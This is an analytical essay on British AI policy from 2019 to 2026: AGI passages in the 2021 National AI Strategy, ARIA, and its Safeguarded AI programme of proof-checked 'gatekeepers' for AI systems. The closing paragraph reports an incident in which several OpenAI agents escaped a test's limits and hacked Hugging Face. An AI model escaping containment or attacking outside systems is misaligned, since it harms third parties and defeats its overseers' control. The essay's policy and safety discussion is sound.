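AGI appeared in one of them, the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), in which ministers told Parliament that they took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". The idea would have been familiar to readers of Cummings's blog, but he had left Number 10 ten months earlier, and as recently as June he had complained that AGI was not a focus of government thinking.

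### The earlier documents

The 2019 Conservative manifesto mattered to the advisers because it promised the research agency. In July 2020, with Cummings still in Number 10, the government published an R&D Roadmap for all of British science. Six months later the AI Council, the committee of outside experts that advised ministers, drew on the R&D Roadmap for its own *AI Roadmap*. The council took up the earlier document's promise to attract top foreign researchers and its idea of "moonshots", risky programmes that each aim at one difficult goal. Cummings would have liked both, but neither is specific to AGI.

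The AI Roadmap was advice to the government rather than policy. The council's twenty members consulted more than a hundred other experts and made sixteen recommendations. Above all, they asked for a national AI strategy. The roadmap opened with an estimate that AI could add 10% to British GDP in 2030. It urged the government to plan "for the next 10-50 years" and suggested a moonshot on methods for making AI safe, ethical and explainable, so that more sectors would use it. It did not mention AGI or catastrophic risk. The closest it came was a warning that people who don't understand AI would be vulnerable to "over-persuasive hype or misplaced fear".

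Several people involved knew the arguments about AGI. Marc Warner, the head of Faculty and Ben Warner's brother, was a member of the council. The council thanked two contributors, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor whose warning about robots Cummings had quoted in 2019. AGI still did not appear in the document. Perhaps nobody raised it, or perhaps the members thought it would not help a plan for winning the public's trust.

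On 22 February 2021 two junior ministers answered a House of Lords committee that had been following AI policy. Their letter and replies, published as the UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), cover data, ethics, jobs, regulation, autonomous weapons and visas. They do not cover AGI or catastrophic risk. The ministers cite the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, but only for a survey of where AI researchers would like to work. (Some 35% chose Britain and 58% the United States.)

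This omission is weak evidence about what ministers thought, because they were answering the committee's recommendations one by one and none was about AGI.

The Integrated Review, the government's review of foreign and defence policy, followed in March. Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther (2021) discussed it in *Future Proof*, a report from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. Toby Ord is an Oxford philosopher who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. They were pleased that the government wanted to prepare for "low-probability, catastrophic-impact threats", but they found the review "surprisingly light on AI". On that subject they picked out only the plan for a new AI strategy and a centre to speed up the use of AI. They would probably have mentioned a commitment on AGI if there had been one.

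The government's Innovation Strategy of July 2021 named AI as one of seven "technology families" in which Britain was strong. Officials chose the seven based on the quality of British research, the capacity of British industry and the size of the global opportunity. These criteria are reasons to invest in AI and have little to do with its dangers.

Three of the documents are wholly about AI:

| Document | AGI | Long-term safety | Catastrophic risk |
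|---|---|---|---|
| AI Roadmap, January 2021 (advice) | No | Planning for 10–50 years; a moonshot on safe AI | No |
| Reply to the Lords, February 2021 | No | No, only the safe use of existing systems | No |
| National AI Strategy, September 2021 | Yes, five times in two passages | Yes | Yes |

### What the strategy promised on AGI

The strategy is a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower". In the foreword, Kwarteng and the digital secretary, Nadine Dorries, promise to build the most "pro-innovation" regulatory environment in the world. Most of the text is about skills, visas, data, computing power, investment and getting businesses to use AI. The government discusses AGI in a section of the introduction called "The longer term" and again at the end of the chapter on regulation. These two passages total about 630 words, or 2 to 3% of the strategy.

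"The longer term" begins sceptically, noting that since the 1950s people have kept promising breakthroughs that stay "about 20 years away". The government concedes that AGI may sound like science fiction, but points out that concern about it is "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". Its "first focus" is on existing systems, but it also takes "the firm stance" that Britain must watch how the technology develops, take the possibility of AGI seriously, and steer AI in "a peaceful, human-aligned direction".

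The government then returns to nearer problems. It writes that AI could change the world as much as the car or the internet did, "long before any system 'wakes up'". That phrase misses the point of the alignment problem, which does not depend on a machine waking up. Omohundro's argument about self-protecting machines, for example, applies whether or not they are conscious. The drafter may have been joking, or may not have known the arguments very well.

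Nearly every sentence in favour of taking AGI seriously comes with another that qualifies it. The drafter may have expected sceptical readers, or people with different views may have negotiated the text. Either would be normal in a document that commits several departments to action.

The footnotes give some idea of what the drafter had read. In the web version of the UK Government's *National AI Strategy*, the sentences on AGI cite a 2016 Technology Review article by Russell and Allan Dafoe, "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence". They also cite Russell's book *Human Compatible* and a paper on the ethics of AI from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The word "existential" appears only in the article's title. In the text, the government refers to "extreme risks" from AGI but does not say that AGI could kill everybody.

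The passage at the end of the regulation chapter opens with the sentence about non-aligned AGI, then turns immediately to existing risks, such as deepfakes and attacks on infrastructure. The government wants to protect the country from "bad actors using AI" and from "risks inherent in unsafe future versions of the technology itself". Those last words come close to describing the alignment problem. In his 2019 UN speech, Johnson had been serious only about people misusing machines.

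The government attached several promises to this:

| Who would act | What they would do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Office for AI | Coordinate work across government to assess long-term safety and risks, including how much technical expertise the government has and what research infrastructure is worth | None |
| The government generally | Monitor progress in AI more precisely and quickly | None |
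| The government generally | Set up "horizon scanning", which means looking for early signs of future developments, to make itself more aware of AI safety | Six months |
| Central government and the national security agencies | Consider "narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue" | None |
| The government, with defence, national security and leading researchers | Learn how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks | A year or more |
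| National AI Research and Innovation Programme | Support safety through its work on the theory of AI | None |

Most of these are promises to find things out. None of them would require AI companies to do anything, and the government did not set a budget for any of them. The promise about security is unclear, since officials could "consider" AI as a top-level issue and decide that it was not one. The promise to assess long-term risks "accurately" was optimistic, since even Shane Legg of DeepMind had doubted that anybody could put a good figure on them.

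The passage mentions one real power, the National Security and Investment Act, which lets ministers block takeovers of sensitive companies. The government meant to use it against "a small number of potentially concerning actors". Ministers could have used a law like this to stop Google buying DeepMind, a sale Cummings had complained about. But the Act deals with ownership, and changing a company's owner does not make its AI systems better aligned.

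Of the 39 actions summarised near the front of the strategy, only the horizon scanning and the work on catastrophic risks also concern long-term safety, and neither is among the ten due within three months. Elsewhere the government celebrates DeepMind's success in predicting the shapes of proteins, but it does not mention the company in either passage on AGI. Like Cummings in March 2019, the government wanted both a powerful AI industry and more caution about where AI was heading, and did not explain what it would do if the two conflicted.

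Still, the passages were a real change from February, when ministers had written thousands of words on AI policy without mentioning the subject. People who had spent years trying to interest governments in it were delighted. In a joint statement, Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh, from the Oxford and Cambridge centres that study existential risk, praised the government for "taking a leadership position" and said it now had to fund its commitments in the coming Spending Review.

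### Who put AGI into the strategy?

The Office for AI published the strategy, which does not name its drafters. The government credits the AI Council with "a central role in gathering evidence" for it. The council had left AGI out of its own report in January, eight months before the strategy, so it probably did not raise the subject itself. But it kept consulting people about the strategy after that report, and one of them may have raised it.

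Logan Graham, who was still a special adviser in September 2021, claims in a CV to have written the document, and seems to be the only person to have made that claim. If this is true, someone Cummings had recruited either wrote the passages on AGI or chose to keep them. No other evidence links the advisers so directly to the text.

The claim should be discounted somewhat, because people often overstate their roles on CVs. "Conceived of" is also hard to reconcile with the public record. The Lords committee had asked for a five-year AI strategy, and the AI Council for a national one, when ministers would say only that they were considering it. Graham had been in post since July 2020, however, and may have suggested it privately before either of them. The strategy also contains detailed plans for schools, hospitals, defence and immigration, which one adviser could hardly have written alone.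 Graham may therefore have led the drafting but taken the paragraphs on AGI from an official or a researcher.

Even if Graham wrote every word, the concern about AGI may not have come from Cummings. Graham had studied at Oxford, where Bostrom and Ord worked, and could have encountered the arguments there. Cummings would then have influenced policy by bringing someone with the right knowledge into Number 10, rather than by persuading the government to worry about AGI.

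**James Phillips** was also still in post, and the timing fits well if his team's conversations with worried AI researchers took place mostly in 2021. But he does not seem to have claimed any part in the strategy. If he had helped to get AGI into it, his complaint in 2023 that nothing had been done for years would be odd, unless he thought the passage had achieved nothing.

Cummings is the least likely of the three to have been involved. In June 2021 he said he expected no serious attention to AGI under Johnson, which suggests that he either did not know the strategy was coming or did not think much of it. Johnson's government published it three months later, though Cummings could fairly say that two passages in a long document do not amount to serious attention.

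Some other parts of the strategy resemble the advisers' views. The government observes that AI breakthroughs have come disproportionately from "a small number of luminary talents and their trainees", which is close to the thinking behind ARIA. It also wants better monitoring of progress, and Cummings had long wanted better forecasting in Whitehall. But many people who followed AI research thought the same, so these passages are consistent with an adviser's involvement but do not show it.

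### Researchers and officials

There is also a strong case that outside researchers influenced the government's AI strategy. Ord and colleagues published *Future Proof* in June 2021, three months before the strategy, and said they wanted the government to deal with extreme risks in its "upcoming AI strategy". They warned that a human-level AI "not aligned with the objectives and values of humans" would be an extreme risk. They also made practical proposals, some with prices, and several resemble what the government later promised.

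| Proposal in *Future Proof* | Yearly cost | Nearest promise in the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Track progress in AI research | £600,000 | Monitor progress; set up horizon scanning |
| Bring technical AI experts into government | £1.5 million | Evaluate the government's technical expertise |
| Test AI systems for flaws throughout their lives | £200,000 | A plan for "AI assurance", meaning independent checks on AI systems |
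| Give free computing power to safety research and other socially useful work | About £35 million | Review Britain's computing needs; assess the value of research infrastructure |
| Spend more on AI safety research | No figure | A research programme whose work on theory would support safety |
| Keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons | No figure | None among the 39 actions |
| Change the Ministry of Defence's definition of autonomous weapons | No figure | None among the 39 actions |

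The subjects overlap considerably, but the government promised less than Ord and colleagues wanted. For example, they proposed hiring experts, while the government promised to evaluate how much expertise it had. Money can't have been much of an obstacle for the cheaper ideas. The first three proposals in the table would together have cost £2.3 million a year, and the government said it had invested more than £2.3 billion in AI since 2014.

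One of the two proposals with no match concerns AI in nuclear weapons systems. Cummings was worried about this in 2019, so one might expect a drafter working from his list to include it. But the Ministry of Defence might not have wanted to discuss nuclear weapons in a public document about AI.

The wording is not enough to tell whether the advisers' interest reached the policy documents. The government describes what AGI might bring as "extreme risks", which is also the main term in *Future Proof*. But in their chapter on AI, Ord and colleagues write about "human-level" AI, while Cummings and the government both wrote "AGI". By 2021 anyone interested in the subject could have used either term.

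Some effective altruists have cited the passage on AGI as an example of *Future Proof*'s influence. The order of events fits, but the report and the strategy could also be similar because both drew on the same small group of experts. In their joint statement, Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh welcomed the commitments on horizon scanning, monitoring, safety research and computing without claiming to have influenced them. This is only weak evidence against influence, since researchers who hope to advise a government again have good reason to let it take the credit.

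These researchers had been pressing the government for some time. Before the Integrated Review came out, Ord told a parliamentary inquiry in *Written evidence (RSK0033)* that Covid had exposed serious gaps in Britain's planning for extreme risks. He thought the pandemic, the review and "the ongoing civil service reforms" together gave the government an excellent opportunity to fix them. Cummings had been the loudest advocate of those reforms, so he may have helped the researchers indirectly by unsettling Whitehall when they had something to propose. Bostrom and colleagues also asked, unsuccessfully, for ARIA to work on risks from AI.

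Officials in the Office for AI could have written the passages on their own. Following the field was their job, and one of the promises gave their office a new coordinating role, which they may have welcomed. But the same office had served as the AI Council's secretariat while the council wrote a roadmap that left out AGI. Something seems to have changed between the winter and September. Officials may have changed their own minds as language models improved, but it is at least as likely that somebody persuaded them.

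### Testing the explanations

Much of the evidence would look the same whoever was responsible.

| Evidence | If the advisers caused the passages | If they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Cummings had written about the danger of AGI in 2019 | Expected | Equally expected, because he wrote it before taking office |
| Phillips and Graham were in post in September 2021 | Expected | Also likely, because they had plenty of other work |
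| Graham claims to have written the strategy | Expected | Surprising, unless the CV exaggerates or someone else supplied these passages |
| AGI is missing from the reply to the Lords in February 2021 | Slightly surprising, though no recommendation was about AGI | Expected |
| Cummings complained in June 2021 that AGI was not a focus | Surprising if he was involved, but not if his former colleagues acted without him | Expected |
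| The promises resemble those in *Future Proof* | Possible, if the advisers had read it or knew its authors | Expected, if the researchers persuaded officials directly |
| Phillips does not seem to claim any credit | Surprising if he was responsible, but not if Graham was | Expected |

The most frequently mentioned facts, that Cummings feared AGI and that his recruits still worked in Downing Street, are weak evidence that the advisers caused the passages, because they are nearly as consistent with the advisers having played no part. Graham's claim is the only evidence that clearly supports the advisers' influence, and it rests on one person's CV. The evidence against Cummings's own involvement is stronger, because he said publicly that the government was not paying attention.

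Several of these explanations could be true together. A researcher could have supplied the ideas, Graham could have put them in the draft, and officials could have added the qualifications. These groups were closely connected. *Future Proof* lists the Prime Minister's Office, without a date, among the bodies Ord had advised, and one of his co-authors had worked in the Cabinet Office. In that case, the advisers would have helped get AGI into the strategy but not originated the idea, and the strategy might have included AGI without them.

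Early drafts would probably answer the question, particularly if they showed who added the two passages and who asked for changes, but none seem to be public.

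## What lasted after the advisers left?

Cummings's departure did not break up the technical group in Number 10. Lee Cain, Johnson's director of communications and another Vote Leave veteran, left the same week, but Warner stayed for another six months, and Mirza, Graham and Phillips stayed into 2022. Laura Gilbert worked under four prime ministers and in late 2023 took charge of the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a team that builds AI tools for departments. The team's work is close to what Cummings had asked for in the January 2020 advert but has little to do with AGI.

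The group lost the person who could call senior officials to a meeting. In June 2021 Johnson set up two more formal bodies. The National Science and Technology Council was a cabinet committee that he chaired, and the Office for Science and Technology Strategy, led by Vallance, supported it. He announced them on 21 June, the day Cummings told his subscribers that AGI would get no serious attention until Johnson had gone.

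Unlike an adviser, a cabinet committee can settle an argument between departments, so on paper science had more weight in Downing Street after Cummings left than before. But Johnson did not set up the council or the strategy office to deal with AGI, and both depended on the prime minister of the day. Liz Truss dropped the council in September 2022, and Rishi Sunak revived it weeks later. In February 2023 Sunak moved the strategy office into a new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which no longer exists. ARIA was created by an Act of Parliament and has outlasted all these changes.

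### ARIA in practice

In July 2022, six months before ARIA formally existed, the government chose Matt Clifford, a start-up investor, as its chair and Ilan Gur as its chief executive. Gur was a materials scientist turned entrepreneur who had helped set up an American energy research agency modelled on ARPA. Neither man had worked for Vote Leave or in Johnson's Number 10, and neither was a university vice-chancellor. Cummings had warned MPs about a "bog-standard vice-chancellor" running the agency.

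In September 2025 the two men gave evidence to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. They praised their own agency, but some of their answers were specific. Kit Malthouse, a Conservative MP, asked how ARIA gets its money, because in his experience officials use each instalment as a chance to interfere. Clifford said ARIA had made its case once and now tells the department's finance staff what it needs. When the Treasury looked for savings across Whitehall, nobody asked ARIA for any. In 2020 the Treasury had nearly stopped the plan for a separate law, but it seems to have respected the result.

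Aria's budget grew after Labour came to power. Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses* (2025) reported a promise of at least £1 billion over the four years to 2030. That October, DSIT (2025) planned £1.22 billion, with yearly funding rising from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30. The 2029/30 figure is about 4% of what UKRI should get that year, and far below the £3 billion to £5 billion a year that Cummings had imagined.

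ARIA's programmes also cost more than the £20 million in the government's example of the flying-vehicle engineer. The first eight directors all launched programmes, and ARIA had committed about £450 million by the time of the hearing, or up to £56 million per director. Gur thought the agency might need 12 to 20 research areas in its first decade. If it runs 20 programmes, each with a 2% chance of a breakthrough on the scale of the internet, the chance that none succeeds is about 67% (0.98^20). Phillips had worried that ARIA might make too few bets for anyone to judge the idea, and that worry looks more serious given how much each programme costs.

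Gur and Clifford responded to some of the early criticism. Gur said that ARIA's exemption from freedom of information law was "not a mandate to operate in secret", and the agency publishes its plans for each programme and asks for comments. For a controversial programme on cooling the climate, it published the contracts and appointed a committee of outside experts. The committee can see everything and can complain in public without permission, but it can't stop a project. Bostrom and colleagues had wanted ethical review to continue throughout the research, so this is roughly half of what they asked for. Gur would not go further because he thought a committee with a veto would be too cautious, and Cummings had said much the same about committees.

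### Safeguarded AI

One of the first eight directors, a software engineer called David Dalrymple (usually known as "davidad"), chose to work on AI safety. ARIA gave his programme £59 million.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) used much stronger language than ministers had in the National AI Strategy. Dalrymple cited a statement by leading researchers and company heads on the risk of human extinction, and wrote about defending humanity against "rogue AIs". He thought the usual safety tests were inadequate. Testers can give a model thousands of questions, or pay skilled people to provoke it, but if it passes, they still know little about how it would respond to questions nobody tried.

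His alternative was a "gatekeeper". Suppose a company wants an AI system to balance a power grid:

1. People build a mathematical model of the grid, with AI's help.
2. They set a limit in terms of the model, such as a maximum chance of a blackout.
3. They train an AI controller that is designed to be easy to verify.
4. Another AI system searches for a proof that the controller stays within the limit in every situation the model allows.
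5. A small, trusted program checks the proof, and the company uses the controller only if the proof is valid.

Nobody has to trust the AI system that writes the proof, because the checker will reject a bad proof. The weak point is the model the proof relies on. If the modellers forgot about cyberattacks, the proof doesn't cover them. Dalrymple accepted this and wanted teams of people to audit the models.

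A safe power grid does not stop somebody else from building a dangerous AGI. Dalrymple hoped to deal with this by changing what governments and companies believed was possible. They could agree to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers until the danger had passed, but they would give up most of its profits while they waited. He guessed that people expected the research to take 30 years and the gatekept systems to earn 3% of what unrestricted AI would. Nobody would want the deal on those terms. If a successful programme changed the estimates to 13 years and 6%, governments and companies would be in a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is each player's best choice as long as the others cooperate too.

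The figures are guesses, and cooperation in a stag hunt can still fail if the players don't trust each other. But this plan for reducing the risk from AGI had a mechanism and a budget, which made it more concrete than what Cummings had offered in March 2019.

The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) reported that ARIA meant to have a working demonstration in one field by the end of the programme. ARIA has since dropped large parts of the plan. According to Dalrymple's account in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he was about to choose a team to develop the specialised AI systems in the autumn of 2025. But leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. He mentioned to two colleagues that he would probably not pick any of the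 applicants. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Gur agreed on a call soon afterwards.

That freed £18 million, which went to the tools for modelling and proof. The decision was probably right, since there is little point in a public agency paying for something that companies are about to produce. It was also very quick compared with the eight months officials had spent on the business case for pure mathematics. The applicants had presumably put a lot of work into their bids and may have been less happy with the decision.

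ARIA then cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids and turned to cybersecurity. It explains in *Safeguarded AI* that it had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way of giving people access to AI than a general-purpose chatbot. That plan assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, an assumption ARIA says events have proved false.

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, a new version of the plan from May 2026, Ammann added that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient. AI agents can write software far faster than people can check it, and Ammann wants the agents to prove that the software is correct too. DARPA set a good precedent by funding formally verified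 software that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter, but those proofs took people an enormous amount of work. Kathleen Fisher, who led the DARPA project, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026. *Ex-DARPA director to lead UK moonshot factory ARIA* (Lewin, 2025) describes her career at DARPA.

The results so far are mostly intermediate. A start-up called HASH interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply-chain workers and built mathematical models of their work. By September 2026 several of the theory projects had closed, including "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. The agency was still looking for cybersecurity teams, and the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

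The change of direction also moved the programme away from AGI. Extinction and rogue AIs, which were central to Dalrymple's case in 2024, are missing from Ammann's version. Secure software would still help against a non-aligned AGI, which might need to break into other computers to do much harm. But it would help in the same way against criminals and hostile states, and would not make the AGI better aligned.

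### Whose idea was the programme?

ARIA's AI programme was probably Dalrymple's idea. *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes it as ARIA funding his own research agenda, and he had spent years working on it. Gur told MPs that ARIA picks directors for their ability and independence of mind, and that they then develop their own programmes. He required the second group of directors to come up with at least one idea besides the one they had arrived with. The board, which Clifford chaired, did not get involved in individual programmes. The other directors in the first group chose subjects such as brain implants, robots, programmable plants and climate tipping points. Only one programme in eight was related to AGI, which suggests that the founders did not build ARIA to work on it.

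Dalrymple's approach resembles Omohundro's idea of provably safe systems, which Cummings knew about, and the formal verification that Bostrom and colleagues wanted the agency to fund. But mathematicians and computer scientists had been working on proofs about software for decades, so Dalrymple did not need to learn about them from a political adviser.

The founders' main contribution was the freedom they gave Dalrymple. He wrote that most people thought guarantees like his were either impossible or too slow to be useful, so an ordinary review panel would probably have turned him down. The same freedom would have let a different director spend the £59 million on another subject, such as batteries.

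### The people

Several people from the advisers' circle later worked on AI policy or safety, though their links to the earlier period vary a lot.

| Person | Connection with the advisers | Later work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| James Phillips | One of them | Co-wrote the Blair–Hague report on AI, June 2023 |
| Logan Graham | One of them | Leads a team at Anthropic that tests AI models for dangerous abilities |
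| Henry de Zoete | Worked with Cummings from 2010 and at Vote Leave | Sunak's AI adviser, 2023–24; government AI and investment adviser from March 2026 |
| Ian Hogarth | Cummings recommended his essay on AI in 2019 | Chaired Sunak's AI taskforce and then the AI Safety Institute |
| Matt Clifford | Chair of the agency they designed | Sunak's representative for the 2023 AI Safety Summit; later Starmer's AI adviser |

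**James Phillips** has the most direct link to later AI policy. He was a lead author of *A New National Purpose*, Tony Blair and William Hague's June 2023 report on AI. The report proposed a national laboratory called Sentinel, which would research and test safe AI with the kind of freedom ARIA had. It also proposed that the government's AI taskforce report directly to the prime minister. Five months later Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute, which tests leading companies' models. The institute resembles Sentinel, and Phillips may have influenced it, but it grew out of the taskforce, which Sunak had announced before the report appeared.

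**Henry de Zoete** had more power over what the government did. He was an adviser in the education department when Cummings was there, then Vote Leave's digital director. He joined the Cabinet Office board in 2020 (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Henry de Zoete*, he led Britain's approach to AI under Sunak, including the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and the creation of the AI Safety Institute. He lost the post when Sunak lost the 2024 election, but Labour brought him back part-time in March 2026, mainly to attract investment.

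The link through de Zoete is weak evidence of continuity, since it mainly shows that he knew Cummings. His career before 2023 was in education, campaigning and companies that saved people money on their bills. Nothing suggests that Cummings interested him in AGI, or that Sunak hired him for that reason. People who run a successful campaign together often go on to work in government, whatever subject is urgent at the time.

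Matt Clifford was not part of the original group. Sunak made him one of his two representatives for the Bletchley summit, where he helped persuade other governments, including China's, to attend. Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns over role at Anthropic* notes that he later devised the AI action plan for Keir Starmer's Labour government. He remained ARIA's chair throughout.

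In September 2026 Clifford, ARIA's chair, announced a job at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* says he was to lead its work with governments outside North America. He planned to stay at ARIA too. Officials had known since 31 July, and had agreed that he would stay out of any decision that could benefit Anthropic. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister that holding both roles was a "clear conflict of interest" (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford resigned two days later. McDonald (2026), the science minister, let him stay until 6 November while the department looked for a successor, and banned any new partnership between ARIA and Anthropic in the meantime.

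Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, pointed out that the safeguards had lasted five days in public. MPs had anticipated a problem like this. In 2021 Carol Monaghan asked Cummings whether extreme freedom would lead to cronyism. At the 2025 hearing, with Clifford beside Gur, Malthouse asked what would stop ARIA's directors from joining organisations they had funded, and Gur said a policy was in development. There is no sign that Clifford did Anthropic any favours. But an agency that relies on trusting a few individuals needs clear rules about where they can work next, and ARIA did not have them nearly three years after it opened.

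### The case for a fresh start

The other reading is that any interest Number 10 had in AGI lapsed after 2021, and that it returned to the subject in 2023 for new reasons.

On 24 May 2023 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the UK government's statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The Guardian reported that Number 10 had acknowledged the "existential" risk of AI for the first time.

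That was fair as a description of the wording, though the National AI Strategy had contained much more about the subject than the 2023 statement, which had only two words on it at the end of a list. The important difference was that in 2023 the prime minister met the people building the systems, and his government had put £100 million into a taskforce that would work on safety, whereas the 2021 passages on AGI had come with no money.

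The timing strongly suggests that Sunak's government took up AI afresh rather than continuing the advisers' work. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. That month, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. In early May, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, left Google and began warning about the technology. The White House called in the heads of leading AI companies on 4 May, nearly three weeks before Sunak did, and no one attributes that meeting to Dominic Cummings's influence.

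In March 2023, eighteen months after the strategy came out, Cummings wrote that he had never heard politicians mention AI alignment. If that was a fair description of Westminster, the strategy's sentence on "non-aligned" AGI had made very little impression there, and the change came in the next two months. He still argues on his website that existing governments will eventually fail to prevent a disaster with AI or some other dangerous technology.

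The case for continuity is stronger for what Britain did next. Many governments were alarmed about AI in 2023, but Britain held the first global summit on AI safety and set up the first state institute to test the leading models. It could move quickly partly because it had people available who already knew the subject or knew how to get things done in Whitehall, including de Zoete, Clifford and Hogarth. Hogarth had been writing about the politics of AI since before Cummings entered Number 10. Cummings had noticed him early, but Sunak appointed him after Hogarth's widely read Financial Times essay that April, which warned about a race to build "God-like AI".

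Some of the people who responded to the new alarm of 2023 had been involved earlier. Their link to Johnson's Number 10 is fairly weak, because only Phillips and Graham had been advisers there, and neither ran the summit or the institute.

By 2026, events had done more than any adviser to make AGI an ordinary topic. In her letter questioning Clifford's new job, Onwurah also asked the AI minister about an incident that July, in which several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. She asked whether voluntary promises from AI companies were still enough.
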